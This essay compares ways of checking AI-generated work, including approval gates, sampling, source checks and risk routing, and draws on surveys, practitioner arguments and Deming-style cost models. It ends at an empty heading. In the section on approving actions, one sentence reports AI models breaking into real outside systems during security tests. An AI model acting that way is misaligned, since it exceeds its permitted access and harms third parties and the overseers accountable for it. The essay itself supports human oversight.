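# Approval gates, sampling and source checks as alternatives to line-by-line review of AI-generated work

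## What an approval gate checks, and what it leaves unread

An approval gate is the point at which someone decides whether to accept a finished piece of work, send it back, or pass it to a closer check. Factories, audit firms and software teams have had such gates for decades. They matter more now because AI systems produce code, reports, notes and mathematical proofs faster than people can read them. Whoever uses this output has to decide how much of it anyone will read first.

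In a full review, the traditional method, a reviewer reads every line, claim or figure before accepting the work. A defect is anything the owner of the work would send back on seeing it, and an escaped defect is one still present when the work goes into use. Full review lets some defects escape because no reviewer notices all of them. The share that a reviewer or automatic check notices, among the defects it looks at, is its detection rate. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), reported that teams at IBM and elsewhere who went through every part of a program's design and code found 82 percent of the known errors in one insurance company's program, and about two thirds in a piece of systems software. Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, a handbook for telephone-equipment plants, warns of "inspection fatigue" and of products that passed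 a check of every unit and still contained a surprising number of defects. The fair comparison for any partial check is therefore a full review that misses some defects.

Three substitutes for full review come up again and again:

- Risk routing sorts work by likely harm, so that low-risk items pass automatically and high-risk items go to a person. It rests on a guess about harm.
- Acceptance sampling applies to a batch, a set of similar outputs that stand or fall together. An inspector examines a random part of the batch and accepts or rejects the whole by a rule fixed in advance. The evidence is an estimate of a rate.
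- A source check compares the output with a known-good source, which is a record, dataset, reference answer or specification that people trust independently of the AI output. The result is a verdict on a particular item.

### A report with 400 claims

Suppose an investment fund asks an AI system for a report on a company it may buy. The report makes 400 factual claims. 120 are figures copied from the company's filings, the accounts and disclosures it must submit to a regulator. The other 280 concern contracts, lawsuits, competitors and managers. Six of the copied figures and 14 of the other claims are wrong, and nobody at the fund knows this.

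Under full review, the approver checks all 400 claims. At five minutes a claim (a guess, and probably a low one for the lawsuits), that takes about 33 hours. With a detection rate of 80 percent, the approver finds 16 of the wrong claims and misses four. Because the approver reads the whole report, they may also notice that page 3 contradicts page 40, or that the report never mentions the pension scheme.

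An approver who samples checks only 40 claims, chosen at random, in a little over three hours. On average, two of the 40 (5 percent) are wrong, which suggests 20 wrong claims in the whole report. American auditors, who work under rules from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), project errors the same way. In an example in its standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, an auditor finds $3,000 of overstatements in 50 items out of 1,000 and projects $60,000 for all 1,000.

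The approver still doesn't know where the other 18 errors are. Correcting the two and approving the report would misuse the sample, since 360 claims remain unread and roughly one in 20 of them is probably wrong. The better use is a rule such as "send the report back if more than one claim in the 40 is wrong". NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards institute's handbook, describes the method's main purpose as deciding whether a lot is acceptable, with estimating its quality secondary. Sampling is also unreliable when a single claim, such as a sentence about a lawsuit, could ruin the purchase, because nine samples in ten will leave that claim out. SAS, a software vendor, likewise considers random checks probably unfit for critical AI work.

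A program can compare all 120 copied figures with the filings in seconds, and PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, gives effective automation as one reason for testing every item instead of a selection. The program checks each figure separately and will find the six wrong ones, provided that it compares the right things. A program that only looks for the number somewhere in the filing will pass last year's revenue presented as this year's, which is a false acceptance (a defective output that passes a check).

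The source also has to be independent of the AI system's work. If the system itself extracted the filings into a spreadsheet, and the program compares the report with that spreadsheet, it will miss any misread digit that appears in both. Auditors face a similar problem when a company gives them electronic information that it received from outside. The PCAOB requires them to test whether the company modified the information, or to test the controls that would prevent this.

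The comparison leaves the other 280 claims unread, so it misses the 14 errors in them. It also misses anything the report should have included but didn't. PCAOB also has a rule of thumb that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from a source where the omitted items would appear, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. For the fund, this means starting from the liabilities in the filings and checking whether each one appears in the report.

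The approver wants to know the predictive value of a pass, which is the probability that the work is free of defects given that it passed a partial check. This probability can be very low. Suppose a much better report has 120 figures that all match and 280 other claims, each with only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 280 claims are right is $0.99^{280}$, or about 6 percent.

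Routing by consequence starts with picking out the claims that would do damage if they were wrong. Suppose 30 claims could stop the purchase if they turned out to be false, such as that the company is within the terms of its loans or that its largest customer cannot leave before 2030. A person checks those 30 in two and a half hours, and the other 370 pass unread. If errors are no more common among the 30 than elsewhere, the person finds one or two and misses 18 or 19. That is a small share of the errors, but they are the most damaging ones if the sorting was right.

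The sorting may well be wrong, since someone has to do it before anyone knows where the errors are, and a dull sentence about a discount rate can matter more than one about a lawsuit. Meta routes software changes this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each proposed change to the codebase for its chance of causing an incident. In the paper's example, flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents, which leaves the other 40 percent among the changes that looked safe. A clean result on the risky items also does not carry over to the others. The PCAOB distinguishes items that an auditor picks for a reason from a sample, and does not allow auditors to project results from them to the whole.

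An approver can combine these methods, as auditors routinely do. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and to sample from the rest as needed. For the report, a program compares the 120 figures, and a person checks the 30 consequential claims and 40 drawn at random from the remaining 250. The person therefore checks 70 claims in just under six hours, instead of 400 in 33 hours. On average, this process finds nine or ten of the 20 defects and leaves the other ten or eleven in the 210 claims that nobody has read. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it assumes that the person misses nothing in the 70 claims. From the random sample, the approver can roughly estimate how many defects the 210 unread claims contain, and has grounds to send the report back if the number is too high.

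### Soundness, reliability and responsibility

An approval can mean that this item is sound, that its producer is reliable on this kind of work, or that someone understands the result and will take responsibility for it. People often treat these as the same thing, partly because a careful full review used to supply some evidence for all three. Approval gates, sampling and source checks can supply evidence for one without the others.

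Matching 120 figures shows that those figures are sound, but it gives the fund very little reason to think that the AI system reads contracts well. Sampling mainly provides evidence of the producer's reliability, and a reliable producer can still have got a particular claim wrong. Reliability is also specific to the kind of work, so a good record on quarterly summaries shouldn't justify a lighter check on litigation. A new version of the model is arguably a new producer.

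Many proposals would loosen the gate after a good record. In an essay on work design, Buteau proposes moving a class of work from full inspection to sampling once its inputs are stable and its error rate is low, then tightening again if errors rise. Meta requires some automated sources of code changes to show 60 days without an incident and few reverts (changes undone after acceptance). The risk in any such scheme is over-trust, which means checking too little because people believe the producer errs less often than it does. Revert counts include only defects that somebody noticed. If sampling stops after the gate loosens, the error rate could climb for a long time before the record shows it.

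Human reviewers have long used reputation in this way, skimming code from colleagues whose work is usually sound and reading newcomers' code closely. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They report that AI has disrupted this habit because reviewers can no longer tell how much attention the named author paid to the code. One developer told them that every change now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

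Understanding is the hardest of the three to get from a partial check. A program can match every figure in the report without anyone at the fund learning anything about the company. People who read the report learn something even when they find no defects. *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, a study of teams at Microsoft, found that reviews were less about defects than developers expected, and that they also spread knowledge and kept teams aware of each other's work. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". A gate could therefore let through no more defects than full review and still leave people in the organisation with less understanding of the work.

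A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer understood the document. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that software projects in the early 1970s counted a requirements document as complete once people had "signed off" on it. They often signed because the deadline had come, and rarely with a clear understanding of the contents.

Responsibility for the work doesn't have to rest with whoever reads it, though. Western Electric favoured sampling partly because it made the shop that produced the goods responsible for their quality. Full inspection had let the shop rely on inspectors to sort out its mistakes. For AI output, the equivalent of the shop is presumably the person or team who ran the system. This works only if they accept that responsibility, and some don't. A reviewer in the study by Newman and colleagues described asking authors about odd choices in their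 code and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that".

### From the factory to the pull request

Western Electric, which made equipment for AT&T, was already using some form of sampling when AT&T built its national telephone network at the start of the twentieth century, according to *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter on statistical quality control. Dodge and Romig (1929) later supplied the theory in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, which used probability to accept or reject whole lots at the least inspection expense. In the tables they developed, a lot with too many defective pieces in its sample went to full inspection. The American military adopted the method in the Second World War. Ammunition had to be sampled because testing a bullet destroys it. The wartime scheme also moved a supplier to tighter inspection when its quality slipped.

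Western Electric still inspected every unit in new or very small production runs, and whenever a requirement was so critical that one defective piece might injure someone.

Auditors made the same shift more slowly. Matthews (2006) found that British audits consisted largely of checking vouchers and additions in detail until the 1960s. As clients grew larger and more professional, auditors turned to sampling and to testing the clients' own systems. From the 1980s they relied on risk assessment, which Matthews links to commercial pressure on audit firms. Neither explanation has much to do with catching more errors. The PCAOB says auditors accept some uncertainty because examining all the data takes time and money, and that when the consequences of a mistake are too serious to accept that uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything.

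Software review began with reading all of the code. Fagan, who came to programming from hardware manufacturing, brought inspection with him. A team of about four people went through the code together and covered every instruction at least once, at around 150 lines an hour for systems software. With two sessions a day of at most two hours each, a team could cover about 600 lines a day. If the corrections touched more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan also insisted on explicit exit criteria, because a checkpoint without them was "too negotiable to be useful". Modern code review is much lighter, but it still depends on a person reading the code. One or more colleagues look at a pull request, comment on particular lines, and approve it or ask for changes.

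Reviewers at Meta could keep up until recently, but Adams and colleagues report that the amount of code per change roughly doubled within a year and the number of changes per developer rose by half, while the share reviewed within a day fell. In *Agentic Code Quality*, Osmani (2026) writes that AI agents produce too much code for anyone to read, and proposes giving each change more or less autonomy depending on its risk, the evidence for it and its track record. *The End of Code Review* (2026) rejects human review of AI-written code as a dead end, while Newman and colleagues note that the Debian project requires it for every change.

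Even when the official rule is full review, approvers may not read everything. Buteau describes managers who start skimming because there is too much to inspect. Such an approver might read only 150 of the fund's 400 claims with any care but sign for all of them. The fund would then have a partial check and no record of which 250 claims went unread.

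## Surveys and practitioners' arguments about reading every line

Developers still read much of the AI-written code they accept, although many doubt they can keep doing so. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on a developer's behalf (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate, but about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code.

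The 203 respondents are not a random sample of developers. The researchers, most of them at North Carolina State University, spread the survey through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. They then used Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, to reach developers outside North America. Respondents could receive $6. Of 583 submissions, the researchers threw out 122 for problems such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks, including five from respondents who identified themselves as bots. Completion times in the social-media group fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, and the researchers excluded all 251 remaining responses from that group that took less than 13 minutes. Finally, they looked closely at 38 responses and dropped seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

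The 69 percent figure can't be generalized from such a sample to all developers. People who are keen on agents may be more likely to answer, and the 13-minute rule probably removed some honest respondents who type fast. The survey can still show that a practice exists and whether two habits are correlated among respondents. The key results were also in the same direction in both recruitment channels. But all of them are self-reported, and developers may well overstate how carefully they read.

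A second survey, a LeadDev poll described in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026), has a different weakness. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so gains from the impression that human reviewers are overwhelmed. The poll surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Review capacity was named as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software by 45 percent. But 82 percent also said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, which does little to support CodeRabbit's case for automatic review.

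That 82 percent is well above the half that Wu and colleagues found, probably because they asked people whether their own review was careful. The LeadDev respondents don't seem to be describing careful reading. Of them, 58 percent said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked whether it ran and passed its tests. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them don't fully understand the code themselves, even though they work where developers review nearly all of it. Half of the respondents in the university survey likewise said they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

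An official rule is therefore weak evidence of how closely anyone reads. According to an earlier LeadDev report, 57 percent of organisations require manual human review of all AI-generated code. Few would know if that review were failing, since only 22 percent of respondents in the later poll said theirs track escaped defects. Routing changes by risk may not work much better, since 68 percent said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

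### How heavy workloads lead to shallow review

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) investigated why code review changes when agents write the code. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and had a language model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They then built a causal theory from those labels, largely by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 links between them.

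In the theory, agents produce more code, so each reviewer has more to read and gives each change less attention. Reviewers also lose the motivation to do the job well. AI-written code tends to look clean and professional, which makes them even less careful, and often no human author can explain why it was written that way. Shallow review then leaves the team understanding less of its own software, which makes the next review harder. But in the same theory, reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely and catch more, though they take longer.

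Agarwal and colleagues describe what practitioners believe. They say the theory is proposed and has not been validated, and they warn that some of their sources may be vendor advocacy or written by language models. Their work is mainly useful for stating claims precisely enough to test.

Their own attempt to measure the change on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, shows how hard the testing could be. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for pull requests written by people. The fall may not mean that developers are taking more care, because for 40 percent of the agents' pull requests the only reviewer was the developer who had run the agent. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer,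 but less if the developer counts as the author.

### Four positions on how much to read

Matteo Collina chairs the technical steering committee of Node.js, software that runs many web servers. In *The Human in the Loop* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), he says he hands security fixes, bugs and new features to AI and then reviews every line that ships. He doesn't consider passing tests sufficient. For a security fix, he asks whether it closes the line of attack, whether the AI missed unusual cases, and whether it is the right fix or merely one that works. His output now depends on how fast he can review, and he thinks it should.

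Collina's main argument is that "the moment I stop reviewing is the moment I stop being responsible". He also has relevant experience, since open-source maintainers have always spent much of their time judging code from strangers. He admits to having shipped contributions he did not fully understand, and says that every time this led to bugs that were harder to fix and behaviour that was harder to explain.

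In *AI Coding Tip 006*, Contieri turns the same view into a rule for the person who runs the agent: "If you can't explain all your code, don't commit it." The rule has no exception for simple changes. A reader who agreed with the rule commented that everyone skips it.

That comment points to the practical difficulty. When a team produces code faster than people can read it, the team can keep a rule of reading everything only by shipping less, which Collina accepts. Reading and responsibility are also less closely linked than he suggests. In the LeadDev poll, 48 percent said the person who requested a change is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 14 percent chose the person who approved the change. People can evidently hold someone responsible for code that nobody read, though the poll doesn't show whether that person could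 repair it if it failed overnight.

Brian Houck argues in *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) that code review should be kept for what people learn from it. The article appeared in the newsletter of DX, a company that studies developer productivity. Houck would give routine checks to machines, and he doesn't want developers to read more code. He praises Meta's automatic approval of lower-risk changes because it saves human attention for the rest.

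Houck worries about losing everything else that happens in a review. Junior developers see how experienced ones weigh a trade-off, colleagues learn how a part of the system works, and people explain and question the reasons for a design. "It just shouldn't reduce the amount we learn from it", he writes of AI and review. Without this learning, he argues, teams build up "cognitive and intent debt" (an idea he takes from Margaret-Anne Storey), a growing gap between what the software does and what anyone understands about why. Each decision to skip a review can be reasonable by itself, so a team may not notice that it has stopped understanding its own system until an outage or a handover months later.

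Houck relies on a Microsoft study, *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, which found that only 14 percent of review comments were about defects. The figure supports his claim that review does other things, but it doesn't show that review is bad at finding defects. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes this objection to a similar number from another Microsoft paper. Suppose a change has two defects, and a reviewer finds both while making 12 other comments. Then 14 percent of the comments are about defects, and the detection rate is 100 percent. If the change had 20 defects, the same 14 comments would mean a detection rate of 10 percent.

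Others argue even more strongly that review serves a social purpose. Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang (2025), points out that if he only wanted a fault fixed, he could paste his comment into the AI tool himself. He writes the comment because the person running the tool either didn't see the fault or didn't agree that it was one, and the two of them need to settle that. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph argues that reviewers should share knowledge and encouragement with human authors, but that a model has no experience to appeal to, so for its code they should strengthen the automatic checks instead. Glyph also tells readers not to rely on review to catch bugs. The two views are compatible because someone is usually responsible for the model's code, and Yang's comments are meant for that person.

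**Review by exception.** Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argued with Houck on a conference panel and later wrote *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) in reply to his article. She accepts nearly all the benefits he lists but asks, "why are we waiting until code review to do all of those things?" By then, she argues, somebody has already built the thing, and it is too late for the important conversation about whether to build it that way.

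Laycock would move each benefit of code review to an earlier stage. Juniors should learn by pairing with an experienced engineer who is still thinking through the problem. Teams should compare designs at a whiteboard before anyone writes code or instructs an agent to, and can then turn the important architectural constraints into automatic tests. People would still review some finished code, such as changes that cross a security boundary, could break a great deal at once, or leave the team unsure. Laycock says that putting an AI reviewer in the old human role would be "automating the ceremony rather than questioning why the ceremony exists".

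She shares Houck's fear of cognitive debt but doubts that compulsory pull requests do much to prevent it. "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs", she writes (a diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes). Houck gets some support from the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues read, many of whom fear that a reviewer who attends only to intent and architecture never learns how the code behaves, however hard they concentrate. One wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish". Laycock would presumably answer that pairing covers the details too, but it's unclear who learns them if the agent writes the code while two people watch.

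Faster code generation also weakens her argument about timing. *socialize the plan* (2026) notes that a late objection to a design is harmful because it wastes the work of building it. If an agent can quickly produce a new version, discussing a finished draft wastes much less work. *Refinement Code Review*, by Laycock's colleague Martin Fowler, proposes reviewing code later, when a programmer next has to work on it. Code that nobody opens again never gets reviewed, which Fowler thinks is mostly fine if the tests are good. He makes an exception for security, where code can work for years before an attacker finds a vulnerability.

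In *Human PR Review Is Next* (2026), William Martin adopts the rule "I will not read a line of this code". He concedes at the outset that this isn't safe. He treats the risk as a tradeoff for the speed he has already accepted in writing code, and asks what would have to replace reading.

Instead of reading every line, Martin uses automatic rules, written before the code, to block the faults that AI tends to produce, such as duplication and tests that prove nothing. Several different models then review each change, one seeing only the diff, another the whole codebase, and another only the specification. Their findings go back to the agent, which fixes the code and submits it again. Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports live American football scores, he would check that the scores match what is happening on the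 field, that answers arrive within 200 milliseconds, and that no passwords leak into the logs.

The best part of Martin's argument is that the new checks must not come from the same source as the code. He reasons that the old process worked because someone other than the author understood the code. The live scores fully qualify as a known-good source. His tests are weaker because the agent writes them and he doesn't read them either, relying on more automatic rules to catch bad ones. The reviewing models may also miss some of the same errors, and he acknowledges that they can all reach the same wrong conclusion if the specification is wrong. He says he hasn't fully solved the problem of keeping the requirements accurate at this speed.

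In *someone still has to sign it*, Randall says he has also turned many of his review comments into automatic rules. He thinks highly of the results but describes the process as "all halving". If each rule removed half of the remaining defects, five rules would cut 100 defects to about three. Each new rule takes more effort and catches less, and the number of defects never reaches zero.

The usual answer to the remaining defects is to catch them quickly once the software is in use. Rootly, an incident-management company, describes releasing changes gradually, watching for anomalies and rolling back automatically when errors rise. This suits failures that monitoring can detect and someone can undo. It helps less with Collina's example of a faulty financial tool that leads a customer into a bad trade, because rolling back the software does not recover the customer's money.

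### Disagreements about the purpose of review

The four positions overlap more than their titles suggest. Houck and Laycock would both send risky changes to a person and leave routine checks to machines. Martin lists the same losses as Houck: people stop learning the codebase and lose sight of what their colleagues are building. He says these losses matter to him, but teams will have to make up for them in some other way.

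The practitioners differ mainly on what review is for, and therefore on what evidence could settle the matter. A finding that AI reviewers catch more defects than people do would considerably strengthen Martin's case. It would have little bearing on Houck's, because a team might learn nothing from a review even if it caught every defect. It also wouldn't persuade Collina, who wants a person to be able to answer for the code. Deciding between Houck and Laycock would require comparing teams that pair and design together with teams that review finished changes, to see which can better explain and repair their systems a year later.

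Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in circumstances. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that a solo developer with no users and a team looking after a ten-year-old application have different problems. Martin says only that he has changed his mind about his own work, while Collina maintains software that many other people build on. Beck, in *party of one for code review*, observes that the traditional arguments for review all assume several people working slowly enough for review to be feasible. A person directing a group of agents may have no colleague to share knowledge with.

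### Approving actions as well as output

All four positions are about code that somebody has finished or is about to build. An agent can also do harm while it works. It can delete a database, read a file of passwords, or send confidential data to an outside service, and then produce a flawless pull request. Similarly, all 400 claims in the fund's report could be right even if the AI system had revealed the planned purchase by emailing the target company's largest customer to confirm one of them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described models that broke into real outside systems during security tests, which no later check of their finished work could have prevented.

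Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish code review from action approval. In code review, a person examines something that already exists and can return to it later. In action approval, the agent stops mid-task to ask permission to run a command or open a file, and the developer has to predict what will happen.

Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be chance. But the survey doesn't prove that the two habits are unrelated. Careful code reviewers could be a good deal less likely to approve actions this way, or even somewhat more likely.

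Approving without a close look was most common for access to the internet or other outside services, at 36 percent, and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 percent. The researchers don't treat this as a mistake, and it can be sensible for a familiar, harmless command, but it's harder to defend for sensitive files. Developers who inspected diffs looked more closely at several of the dangerous types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

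Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make respondents review more closely. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, against 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could make people both more likely to hear about incidents and less careful about approvals. The researchers suggest that some developers watch the agent's output and interrupt it when needed, instead of studying each request. People may also stop paying attention when the requests keep coming. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

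How much freedom developers give agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the stakes. Respondents rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2 percent. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, so approval requests probably get the least scrutiny where agents do the most.

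A gate on finished work could cover some of this if it also received a record of what the agent did, but only 20 percent of respondents said they log or audit agent actions. Restricting what an agent can reach, as 53 percent do, doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. Wu and colleagues recommend routing actions by risk, so that harmless ones go ahead automatically, risky ones need approval, and some are never allowed. They also recommend that agents preview what an action will change and save checkpoints so that developers can undo mistakes. A checkpoint can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo sending a password to an outside server, so limits on that kind of action have to be in place before the work starts.

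## Cost models: when checking everything is worth the time

People who argue about reading every line rarely estimate the cost of the defects that reading would catch. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, included that cost in a rule for factories buying parts. The rule divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of the trouble a defective part causes later in production. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below. Deming (1989) calls this the all-or-none rule in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*.

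Inspecting a part costs the same whether it is good or bad. Skipping the inspection costs, on average, the defect rate times the cost of one defect. The option that costs less for a randomly chosen part also costs less for all of them, so inspecting only some parts costs more than the cheaper of inspecting all or none.

Lijo (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI output in *Counting the Bandages*. Suppose an AI system writes short briefs with nine figures each. Checking a figure takes three minutes, so a complete check takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client takes 600 minutes to put right. The threshold above which checking saves time is therefore 27/600, or 4.5 percent of briefs. If 10 percent of briefs contain a wrong figure, skipping the check leads to an average of 60 minutes of corrections per brief, more than twice the time the check takes. If only 2 percent do, corrections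 average 12 minutes per brief, so checking takes 15 minutes more than it saves.

Whether to inspect everything therefore depends on the costs as well as the defect rate. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) uses a card game in which clubs count as defective, so a quarter of the cards are bad. If inspecting a card costs \$1 and missing a club costs \$10, the threshold is a 10 percent defect rate, and players should inspect every card. If those costs are \$2 and \$5, the threshold is 40 percent, and they should inspect none.

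Checking everything can cost more than it saves. Deming describes a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, although only one or two in 10,000 were bad and replacing a bad one later cost \$30. The tests wasted nearly 30 cents a circuit. With 60 circuits in a set, that came to almost a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

### The conditions on Deming's rule

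Deming assumes that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, and that a defective part always makes the product fail this test. The cost of a defect is then the cost of a repair inside the factory, which the factory can look up. The investment fund's report on a company has no such final test, and the fund may discover a wrong claim only after the purchase. Deming says that when a defect reaches a customer, the repair is a small part of the cost, and the loss of future business can be enormous and impossible to estimate.

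Deming's rule also assumes that inspection catches every error. In his example from a bank, checking a transaction costs 25 cents, correcting an error later costs \$500, and one transaction in 1,000 is wrong. That error rate is above the threshold of one in 2,000, so the bank should check everything. But he adds that checkers of such work may find only half the errors, or two thirds at best. If they find half, a 25-cent check saves an average of 25 cents and the bank gains nothing. For critical work, he recommends that two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare their results.

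The simple comparison with an average defect rate works only if the process is in statistical control, meaning that its results vary only at random around a steady level. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, argues that a manufacturer without statistical control can make no rational prediction about quality or costs. He calls it an achievement and not a natural state. An AI system that gets a new version, new instructions or a new kind of task every few weeks is probably not in statistical control.

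So inspecting nothing is not a rule for people who don't know the defect rate. Even when the rule favours no inspection, Deming wants the buyer to keep looking at some of the incoming material and charting the results. If quality swings unpredictably from one side of the threshold to the other, he suggests checking everything or using a rule by Joyce Orsini:

- If a defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, inspect everything.
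- If it costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much, inspect 200 items from the batch. Accept the rest if all 200 are good, and otherwise inspect the rest too.
- If it costs less than 10 times as much, inspect nothing.

For the briefs, the ratio is 600 to 27, or about 22, so Orsini's rule would require a sample of 200.

Deming saw little use for acceptance sampling outside this unpredictable state. If every brief independently has the same 2 percent chance of containing an error, the number of errors in a sample doesn't help predict the number in the rest. Using the sample to accept or reject the other briefs is then no better than deciding at random, and it takes longer. Sampling is useful when the error rate is unknown or may have changed, which is the usual situation with AI output.

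### How long to check

Deming's inspector either tests a part or doesn't. A reader can give a draft two minutes or twenty, and Lijo's model of checking is about how many minutes to choose. It borrows from search theory, which Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains a defect with probability $q$. If the defect is there, a reader who checks for $V$ minutes finds it with probability

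$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find it. With $\kappa = 5$, a five-minute check finds 63 percent of defects and a ten-minute check finds 86 percent. A defect that the reader finds costs $R$ minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs $c$ minutes later. The expected cost of checking, repairs and escapes together is

$$V + q\,[\,s(V)R + (1 - s(V))c\,]$$

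One more minute of checking saves $c - R$ minutes if it turns up a defect. The chance of that is about $qe^{-V/\kappa}/\kappa$, which shrinks as the check goes on. The reader should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute, since the next minute would cost more than it saves. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^\dagger}\right), \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

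The threshold $q^\dagger$ is the error rate below which even the first minute isn't worth it. In Lijo's example $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, $R$ is 10 and $c$ is 600, which puts the threshold at 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. The formula then gives these results:

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Share of defects found | Drafts that go out with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |
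| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |

A better AI model saves time but doesn't reduce escaped defects, as long as the error rate stays above the threshold. The reader stops checking once the chance that the draft has a defect and the check has missed it falls to 0.85 percent. Drafts from a better model start closer to that point, so the reader reaches it sooner. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes, whether from 30 percent to 3 or from 10 to 1.

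This happens only because readers check less as the AI improves. If the error rate fell from 10 percent to 2 percent and the reader still spent 12.3 minutes on each draft, only 0.17 percent of drafts would go out with a defect. On Lijo's assumptions, that would waste time, because the extra eight minutes of checking would prevent losses equivalent to about four minutes. An organisation that wants fewer escaped defects from a better model therefore has to deliberately maintain its checking time or assign a larger loss to each defect.

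Faster checking reduces escaped defects. If page references beside each figure cut $\kappa$ from 5 minutes to 2.5, both the threshold and the rate of escaped defects halve. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 at a 10 percent error rate, but rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 at 1 percent, because a check that was barely worth the time is now clearly worth it. This is a strong argument for source checks, and for asking an AI system to show where each claim comes from.

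The cheaper check still has to be good. Deming advises running a cheap test and a trusted one on the same 200 items and counting the disagreements, because a defect that only the trusted test catches will cost the full amount later. A cheap test can also serve as a first screen if it never passes a bad item. In his example, the cheap test costs 10 cents, the trusted one costs \$1.20, and 40 percent of items need both. Screening saves 62 cents an item, about half the cost of using the trusted test on everything. Risk routing works similarly, but in the example from Meta, 40 percent of the harmful changes get past the screen, so that screen doesn't meet Deming's condition that no bad item passes.

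### The cost of over-trust

Suppose a reader believes that the AI errs $m$ times less often than it does. The reader stops $\kappa \ln m$ minutes too early, and $m$ times as many defects escape. That is $(m-1)q^\dagger$ extra escapes per draft, each costing $c - R$ minutes more than a defect found in time. Since $q^\dagger(c - R) = \kappa$, the extra escapes cost $\kappa(m-1)$ minutes. Subtracting the checking time saved gives the net loss:

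$$\kappa(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

If an AI errs in 10 percent of drafts but the reader believes the error rate is 1 percent, the reader checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5 percent of drafts go out with a defect. The average loss is 33.5 minutes a draft. A record of the reader's own time would show a gain of about 12 minutes, so anyone who judges the reader by speed will reward the mistake.

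Trusting the AI too little does much less harm. A reader who thinks the AI errs ten times more often than it does spends an unnecessary 11.5 minutes on each draft but prevents losses equivalent to 4.5 minutes, for a net loss of seven. Over-trust is worse because escaped errors grow in proportion to the misjudgement, while checking time grows only with its logarithm. The difference hardly matters for small misjudgements. Over-trust by a factor of two loses 1.5 minutes per draft, and under-trust by the same factor loses one.

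The formula for over-trust holds only if the reader still checks a little. If an AI makes errors in 2 percent of drafts, a reader who over-trusts it tenfold skips the check entirely and loses only 2.5 minutes on average. Over-trust therefore loses the most time with systems that still make many errors. Lijo also tested the idea on AI reviewers, which checked less and let more errors through when their instructions understated the error rate.

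### The break-even cost of a defect

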